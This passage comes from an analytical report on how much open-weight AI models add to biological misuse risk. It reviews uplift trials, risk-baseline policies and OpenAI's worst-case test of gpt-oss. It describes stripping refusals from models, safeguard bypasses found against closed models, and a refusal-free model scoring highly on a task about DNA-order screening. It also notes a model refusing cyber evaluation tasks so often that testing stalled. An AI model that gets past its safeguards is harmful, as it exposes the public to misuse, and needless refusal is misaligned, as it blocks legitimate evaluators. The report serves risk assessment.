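| Search and the new open model, without refusals | 33% | – |

A developer that publishes any model adding less than 5 points would publish this one after comparing it with the best open model, but would withhold it after comparing it with search or with closed models.

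The number of people attempting the task matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A rise of three percentage points in the success rate means 30 more successes if a thousand people try, but probably none if only five do.

### Small steps that add up

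Now suppose developers publish four more models, one after another, and each adds 3 points to the best open model available at the time.

| Release | Share who complete the task | Added to the previous best open model | Added to search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3 points | 13 points |
| 2 | 36% | 3 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 39% | 3 points | 19 points |
| 4 | 42% | 3 points | 22 points |
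| 5 | 45% | 3 points | 25 points |

Every release satisfies the 5-point policy, yet the completion rate has risen from 30% to 45%. The policy would have blocked a single release that raised the rate by the same amount.

Small steps are also hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33% at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial needs about 3,800 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 33% takes only about 180 per group. With a hundred participants, researchers would usually find no significant difference after any of the five releases, and each developer could truthfully report that result.

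Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, because nobody notices the total rising. They also describe a faster version, in which the least careful developer publishes something dangerous and so lowers the standard for everyone else. Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, shows how this could happen. It applied its "critical" label only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that rule could exempt two equally dangerous models, because the threat could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues report that even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

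*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection more bluntly. It gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would let that laboratory carry on just because others were equally careless. The post also argues that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so each one's share of the risk can't be tiny.

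Withholding the fifth model would still leave people with the fourth, so the completion rate would be 42% instead of 45%, and legitimate biologists would lose a better tool. This argument is correct about the fifth developer's decision, but the same reasoning would have excused every earlier release. A better argument for release is that a higher completion rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because the danger could stay level or even fall if defences improve between releases. The fifth step in Kapoor and colleagues' framework is meant to account for this, but a developer who relies on it should be able to name the defences that have improved.

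Developers could stop the drift by keeping the reference point fixed. If they always compared their models with what people could do in a set year, such as 2023, and agreed not to go more than 20 points above search, the first three releases in the example would pass and the fourth would not. This seems unfair to the fourth developer, who adds no more than the others did. A fixed reference point also works only if all developers comply, since a competitor could publish an equivalent model a month later.

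An absolute limit would instead cap total risk at the level society will accept, whatever earlier models already allow. A developer could apply such a limit by withholding any model that exceeded it, as long as it didn't loosen the limit whenever a competitor published a stronger model. The limit is hard to set. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence.

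Other proposals are more modest. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison after release. Developers can't recall the weights by then, but officials can learn from a new comparison that defences need work, and the next developer can be more careful. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to relax its safeguards after a competitor's release only if its own stayed stronger than the competitor's. That rule could slow a race to weaken safeguards among hosted services, but it does little for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

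Developers should publish two figures, one comparing their model with the best open model and one comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as search without AI. The first figure is a fair guide to what withholding a single model would achieve, but it is dangerous to rely on it alone.

### Whether the information is already online

People often defend releasing a model by saying that all the information it provides is already on the internet. This argument is most convincing for well-known facts. A model that repeats something from Wikipedia adds very little, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, especially for a trained biologist who knows what to search for and can tell a good source from a bad one. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they offered nothing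 beyond what was already on the internet (quoted by Peppin and colleagues).

People often pay for help with information that is freely available. Tax law is online, but many people still hire an accountant to tell them which rules apply and to catch their mistakes. Gopal and colleagues defend their experiment in a similar way, arguing that a model saves people from reading dozens of pages, explains difficult material simply and helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They add that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. They don't claim that the model provides information people could not otherwise find. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) also suggests that language models could make existing abilities accessible to more people. A model can therefore increase the number of people able to use information that was already online.

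The experiment suggests that Llama 2 helped with selecting material. One participant said it was a good starting point for finding papers, even though the papers it named were often fake. It also explained and summarised scientific work, which readers traditionally had to do themselves when using a search engine. But it was poor at correcting errors and introduced many of its own, which participants often could not recognise. Gopal and colleagues could recognise these errors, and they got further with the same model in less time. They expected later models to make fewer mistakes, so Llama 2's failures are weak evidence of how well a model from 2026 can correct a beginner.

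Correcting errors is also where a model differs most from search. A search engine can find a page about common reasons why cell cultures die, but the reader has to work out which one applies. With a model, the user can answer questions about what the culture looked like, get a suggested cause, and get a revised suggestion if the next attempt fails. People can get similar help from an online forum, but they have to describe their work to strangers, who may wonder what it is for. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can get this help without describing their work to anyone else.

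None of this proves that the help is large. A model's explanation may be no better than a good video, and a confident wrong answer can leave a beginner worse off than a search would have. Finding the relevant page online can't settle how much the model helps, which requires a trial that includes a search-only group.

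## Measuring help beyond internet search

Since 2024, researchers have run several trials comparing people who use AI models with people who use only internet search, mostly on written tasks and occasionally in a laboratory. The results seem to conflict. Novices with models answered biology questions much better than novices with search alone, but were no more likely to finish a laboratory project.

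### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, set them the same task, and randomly assign them to use either internet search alone or search and a model. If people chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or enthusiasm explained the difference in results.

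To measure what AI adds to internet search, a trial needs a comparison group that uses search but not AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial so far in a biology laboratory. The researchers blocked AI tools on the search-only group's devices and network. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask friends for help. Four of the 76 people in the group still admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

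Assessors should not know which group produced the results, since someone who expects models to help may score the group with a model more generously. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples, mixed those from the two groups, and passed them to assessors with no names attached. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have changed how hard they tried.

Researchers also have to say in advance which result will count. If they make five independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Someone who picks the best-looking result afterwards can easily find a benefit that isn't there. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the work began. They later lowered the pass mark for one task and switched to a statistical test better suited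 to small counts, but made both changes before learning which participants had used models.

### The planning studies of 2024

Neither of the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI found a statistically significant benefit. Participants in both studies wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

Of the 45 participants in RAND's study, 36 formed the twelve teams in the main comparison, and the other nine formed extra teams with different experience. Some of the twelve teams had only internet search, while others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable each team's plan for a fictional attack was. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the search-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Each team submitted one plan, so the comparison had only about four plans per condition and could have detected only a very large effect.

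The models in RAND's study had their usual safeguards, and participants had trouble getting past them. The study therefore measured how much a safeguarded chatbot added to internet search in 2023, which is a reasonable thing to measure for a closed model. It can't show how much the same model would have added if someone had removed its refusals, as people routinely do with open-weight models.

OpenAI avoided this problem for its expert participants by giving them a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. Half of the study's 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. All four scores rose, but none of the increases was large enough to rule out chance. The experts' larger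 gains were an early sign that people who already know some biology may benefit more from a model.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only internet search, while others could also use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

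People with models did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. The headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but this number is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices with search alone were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were

0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053.

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of

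0.219 / 1.219 = 18%.

Zhang and colleagues put accuracy with models at just over 17%, about three and a half times the accuracy with search. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to about 12% to 27% accuracy with models if accuracy with search is 5%. Even the low end is a large improvement, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

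The table gives the average scores on three of the tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | Novices with search | Novices with models | Experts with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not stated here | 0.253 | 0.325 |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, which makes the result less striking.

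The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 0.492, about twice the average for novices with models. Most of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when two models disagreed. Some of them probably rejected correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is sensible on a test where the model is usually better at biology than the user, but it is risky in other settings.

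Correcting mistakes seems to have mattered more than explaining concepts. Answers written with a model's help were 37 percentage points more likely to show that someone had corrected a major error than answers written without one. This figure is an estimate because an AI model classified the answers. Participants saw it differently, as 35% named conceptual explanation as the most useful kind of help and only 12% named error detection. Still, the estimate fits the view that a model's main advantage over a search engine is its ability to respond to a particular mistake.

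Models showed no benefit on one long virology exercise, where people with search scored 0.582 and people with models scored 0.534. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important paper for that exercise, so much of the work of finding information was already done. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, the result suggests that a model helps novices less when they are given the right source.

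The trial collected many answers from a small number of people. Ten people without science backgrounds did six of the eight tests, alternating between search and models over two months. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the two longer exercises, usually one task each. Using the same ten people in both conditions controls for many differences between individuals, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

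Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards barely hinder misuse. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the participants were answering test questions and had no harmful plan to reveal. In many cases, there may have been no reason for the safeguards to intervene.

### Novices in a laboratory

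Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the search-only group. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

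The participants were given goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks stood in for the skills someone would need to make a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, gives the success rate for each task.

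| Task | With models | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five with search alone. The difference is too small to support any conclusion, including that models made people perform worse.

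The best evidence that models helped comes from the cell-growing task, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Their success rate was also 14 percentage points higher, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62% without, a statistically significant difference. But attendance could depend on how well the work was going, so the comparison of all 153 people is safer. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

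The researchers then broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people move from one step to the next, so a group with an early lead will usually still be ahead several steps later. The result does suggest that models helped people get started, which matters if a real project has no eight-week deadline.

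The completion rates also show how unequal the novices were. They had to grow cells successfully before they could start producing the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had finished all three tasks. If success at those two tasks were independent, about 16% × 18% = 2.9% of the group with models would have finished all three, and about 2.2% of the search-only group. The actual rates were roughly twice as high for the group with models and three times as high for the search-only group. The same few people tended to succeed at everything, and some of them did it without a model. An average for novices is a poor guide to what these people could do with more time.

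### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The published counts are enough to work out a 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion. The difference is

4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between trials of this size, is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 3.8 percentage points.

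The usual formula then gives −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points, but it is unreliable with only nine successes. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small counts, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points.

So the results are compatible with models lowering the completion rate by about ten percentage points or raising it by about seven. A seven-point increase from 6.6% would more than double the number of novices who finish. Hong and colleagues also express this uncertainty as a ratio. The completion rate with models could plausibly be 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without them.

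They also calculated the trial's power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. They give effect sizes as odds ratios, which convert to the following completion rates if the search-only rate is 6.6%.

| True completion rate with models | Chance of detecting the benefit | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3% (odds ratio of 2) | 36% | 64% |
| 17.4% (odds ratio of 3) | 73% | 27% |

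If models had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably have missed it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

The trial was underpowered because the work was much harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the search-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. The next trial can use their realistic estimate of how often novices succeed without AI to choose a better sample size or an easier task.

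A developer who wants to use a trial as evidence of safety needs to show more than a non-significant difference. It should state in advance the largest increase it would accept, then run a trial big enough to rule out anything larger. A developer with a limit of 5 points could not rely on this trial, because its interval extends to almost 7.

Combining the tasks gives a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five, after seeing the data, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one unlikely, for novices with these models. But the estimate applies to a single typical task, not a whole project.

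The result surprised most experts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people with search and 27% of people with models would finish the core tasks, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's predictions. They also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently did not expect success in a teaching-style laboratory to translate directly into harm.

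### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot suggested a benefit but was far too small to establish one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without.

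With five people in each group, the group with the model would lead by four successes to three, or by more, half the time even if the model had no effect. One group would need at least four more successes than the other to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. An expert also briefly helped anyone who was stuck, which certainly raised the success rate of people without the model and probably narrowed the gap.

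Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail how people use the model and where they get stuck. Their own observations support this. While they were designing the study, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A success rate would not have revealed either problem. But officials deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish still need to know the size of the effect, which can't be determined by closely observing ten people.

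### What the transcripts revealed

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks weakens the common view that the laboratory trial proves tacit knowledge protects against misuse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this work by SecureBio and RAND on the DNA task, which had the lowest success rate of the three core tasks among participants who had access to models.

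Before starting at the bench, participants had to decide at the computer which materials to use and how to combine them. A language model ought to be good at this. In the original scoring, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if nearly everyone had made the right decision and most had then failed at the bench work.

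Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several items, of which only some were right. They checked the notebooks to see what people actually used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. That leaves

60 − 27 − 4 = 29 people

who could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41% instead of the 21% that the original scoring implied.

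The models' advice was often wrong, and a novice was unlikely to notice. Hong and colleagues had also seen signs of this. People with models sent their first request for materials sooner than people with search, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

A rough calculation suggests that the group's success rate could have been twice as high without the bad advice. If all 60 people had made the right decision at the computer, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 16% in the actual trial and 18% with search alone. This estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right decision may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have failed more often even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves say only that the rate could be as high as 41%.

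Better advice on this one task would not have removed the other obstacles. Only 18% of the people with access to models produced the virus, so at most 18% could have completed the core tasks unless the models had also helped with virus production.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but correct answers to old questions don't show that a model helps people finish experiments. SecureBio also has a position in this debate, since it published an article that calls the tacit knowledge barrier a myth. The count from the notebooks is more persuasive than the forecast because it is based on what participants did.

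### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

The two large trials contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. In the computer trial, models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. A laboratory project requires a long series of decisions, so someone whose model gives much better advice than a search engine can still fail if that advice is wrong at one important point.

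Written tests also leave out some of the user's work, because an expert has already identified the problem, described it in the correct terms and decided what information to include. A novice at the bench may know only that something looks cloudy. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often didn't know what to ask or how to recognise an incomplete answer. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although that is an obvious way to ask about something you can't describe.

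People who used the models heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells than people who used them less. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became somewhat less confident in them, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Wrong advice, poor questions and lack of manual skill probably all contributed, and the trial was not designed to separate them. The distinction matters for forecasting because the first two obstacles may disappear quickly, as better models should make fewer errors and need less careful questions. Manual skill will probably improve more slowly, although cameras and video instruction could help. More than half the search-only group managed to grow cells, even though this was thought to depend heavily on skills that people learn from a mentor.

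### People who already know biology

Almost all the public evidence about trained biologists, who can check a model's advice against their own experience, comes from written exercises. Developers ran many of these exercises to test their own models.

Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a later trial of 33 such biologists, which Anthropic reported with its Claude Mythos Preview model, average scores were 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Assessors still did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

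The scoring gives partial credit, so a plan's score can rise a lot while the plan remains unworkable. A plan that gets nine parts out of ten right earns a high score even if the error in the tenth would make it fail. The scores are therefore good evidence that models improve experts' written work, but poor evidence of how many more experts would succeed. In Anthropic's earlier exercises with novices, models also improved the plans, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

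Not every study of trained people found a benefit. In a small 2025 trial by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, people with graduate training in biology did slightly worse with a model at predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar hazard, although the difference could have been chance. The model's invented facts misled some of them. The participants were working outside their specialism, where a researcher might rely on a model most.

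The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and it calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. There seems to be no public randomised trial that measures how much models help trained biologists in the laboratory, so nobody knows whether the gains on written tasks carry over to that work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, explains that such a trial would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work could be dangerous.

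### What the trials can say about open weights

The laboratory trials used closed models. Hong's participants had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Romero-Severson's had OpenAI's o1. The main models that Zhang and colleagues name in their computer trial were also closed, and their headline result pools all the models that participants used. Meta ran a trial with an open-weight model, Llama 3, in 2024. Pairs of participants spent six hours writing fictional attack plans, and the pairs with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those with the internet alone. Like the RAND and OpenAI studies, Meta's trial measured planning with a model that is now old.

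The closed models in Hong's trial are still a fairly good substitute for open-weight ones, because the developers had switched off the filters that normally screen ordinary customers' dangerous questions. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on general tests, so models of similar ability could probably be downloaded by the end of 2025, before Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Their finding is therefore best read as a rough guide to what open-weight models offered novices at about that time, and it is a poor guide to the models that developers are publishing now.

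An open-weight model could also help more than these trials suggest, because users can train it further or connect it to software that lets it plan, search and check its work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that such software can make a system more capable than the model alone. Hong's participants had ordinary chatbots and four hours of general training in how to use them. Someone who had spent a year learning to get good answers from a model might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

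In other ways the trial was easier than real life. Participants had a working laboratory, paid time and all the materials they needed, and they did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. The trial did not test whether a model could help someone arrange these things.

There seems to be no public wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models yet. The first large trial of novices cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were still working. METR thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes running a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between.

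METR says this schedule suits releases that a developer can reverse. If a trial finds that a closed model helps novices more than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards the same week. The developer of an open-weight model would need the result before publishing the weights. It could run its own trial on the finished model, which would delay the release by months, or wait for a trial of a closed model at least as capable.

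## Testing the model without its safeguards

A laboratory trial takes longer than most developers will wait, so they decide whether to publish weights after testing the model on a computer. Many test the version they plan to release and report how often it refuses unsafe requests. That makes sense for a hosted model, but people who download an open-weight model can change it.

Testing only the release version of a model can be misleading. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss before the company published its weights in August 2025. The release version scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further, the model outscored human experts, who scored about 20%.

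Steph Guerra, who led a 2026 RAND study of several open-weight models, says her team found that removing the models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

Closed models can change just as much without their safeguards. *SecureBio's GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of two versions of an OpenAI model, one with its trained refusals and one without. One task concerned the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The version with refusals declined the task, while the other achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, although its approach would be inconvenient for an attacker. OpenAI decides who can use the version without refusals, but if it had published the weights, other people could have made their own.

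### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace's team wanted to know how good a determined attacker could make gpt-oss at dangerous biology, and whether it would then be better than the models people could already use. They assumed the attacker had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

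OpenAI's researchers then acted as this attacker. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, gave it a web browser and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. They reasoned that if they couldn't push the model past a certain level using the company's most effective methods, outsiders probably couldn't either.

The researchers compared the altered model with one closed model, OpenAI's o3, and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They tested o3 without its refusals. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table gives the results, including those from four further tests run with SecureBio.

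| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding mistakes in laboratory instructions) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (explaining failed experiments) | Lower | Significantly above all three |
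| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About the same | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even after extra training in that skill. The expert benchmark on ProtocolQA, which tests this skill, was 54%, a score that only the top fifth of experts would beat.

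Two arguments supported release. The altered gpt-oss was on the whole no better than o3, which was below High, so gpt-oss was presumably below High too. People could also already download models that were nearly as good, so publishing another would add little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new ability in biology but did not significantly advance what was available. They say this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

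Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker would not need a million dollars to get most of the way to the worst case. Using more computing time to have several copies of the model answer each question, then taking the most common answer, made no difference.

### How far to trust the result

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models they compared with gpt-oss. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added, so the comparison was cautious in this respect.

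The result from TroubleshootingBench fits the conclusion less well. For this test, biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, and the questions focus on hands-on know-how that papers tend to leave out. Even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the rival open models. If troubleshooting matters as much as evaluators think, gpt-oss was a real advance in what people could download, and averaging this result with the other tests makes the advance look smaller.

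OpenAI also judged its own model. It defined the High level, placed o3 below it, chose most of the tests and decided to publish. SecureBio's tests were a useful check and gave slightly less favourable results. The altered gpt-oss matched o3 on them, but mostly scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the same altered copy, because OpenAI sensibly kept it private. They can alter the public weights and run their own tests, but only after the release, when the results can no longer affect it.

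The margin below High may have been thin. In July 2025, less than three weeks before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. Three months earlier, o3 had been one of OpenAI's newest models. The scores don't show whether a model level with o3 is well short of High or only just short of it.

Testing o3 without refusals made sense for judging whether gpt-oss was near the High level. But the test makes gpt-oss look safer than it is when used to measure what publication adds to hosted access, because it ignores o3's safeguards. OpenAI treated the refusal-free o3 as an upper limit on what someone could get by evading those safeguards. Some people do evade them, and *The Next Web*'s "Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't" reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two other closed models,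 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an upper limit is a poor estimate of what a typical attacker would get.

The set of rival models changed even during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had completed its analysis, so DeepSeek's model was the only rival open model in that analysis. A developer who repeated the comparison today would use much stronger rivals, so a far more capable model than gpt-oss could pass the test. To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

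The same weights could also do more with better tools. The browser and other software in OpenAI's study were fairly simple, and the researchers say more elaborate software, or restoring documents that OpenAI had left out of the training data, might have raised the scores. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents, language models that operate software by themselves, can take the first steps in using specialised biological tools. They think this could reduce the expertise a user needs, and they call for tests of whether agents can also design things with the tools.

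Gpt-oss may be too weak to use such tools well. But since developers can't test a model with future tools, they should leave a wider safety margin for open-weight models than for models they can withdraw.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Comparisons between models in biology often rely on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the four SecureBio tests used to evaluate gpt-oss. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, especially troubleshooting failed experiments. Most questions include an image, so evaluators use a smaller set of 101 questions for text-only models such as gpt-oss.

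The questions are multiple choice, but a model has to select every correct answer and no wrong ones. If a question has five statements that could each be true or false, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right. Human experts average about 22%. When SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly before its release, the model scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored about 54%.

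The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but its designers left out openly hazardous material. A vaccine researcher needs most of the same knowledge as an attacker. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions, so its score is a fairly clean measure of ability, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to someone with an obviously harmful aim.

Outscoring every expert is also less impressive than it sounds, because experts often answer only some of the questions and even the best model still gets almost half of them wrong. The VCT, which novices also took in the previous section's computer trial, doesn't test whether someone can notice and describe a problem, or whether a beginner could carry out the answer. *NTI's AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the gap between what AI can do on a computer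 and what happens in a laboratory "a significant constraint".

Some researchers think evaluators give that gap too much weight. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that inadequate tests and too much faith in tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and argue that a language model can describe much of what makes such projects succeed. The example shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work outside an institution, but it concerns chemistry, and one success doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed.

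A low score on the VCT is easier to interpret than a high one. If a model without refusals, equipped with good tools, can't explain why common experiments fail, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through a difficult project. A model with a high score might be able to, but the score doesn't show that the beginner would finish the project.

SecureBio has been adding tests that are closer to real work. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the aim as moving from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to do harm. One of the newer tests, ABLE, has nine tasks that make up a protein-design project. The model has to plan the work, find a suitable structure, choose and run biological models, and pick the most promising designs. All of this happens on a computer, but a model can fail at it in ways that a multiple-choice test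 would miss. On another of the newer tests, for example, GPT-5.5 showed strong biological reasoning but sometimes submitted code with simple formatting errors.

### How close open-weight models come in biology

The gpt-oss study contains an early estimate of the gap. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by August the altered gpt-oss matched it on SecureBio's tests. This lag of less than four months agrees with the general estimates for later models. But both models came from the same company, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly other developers can catch up.

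Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, all of which had both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused cyber tasks so often that SaferAI could not complete that part of the evaluation. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

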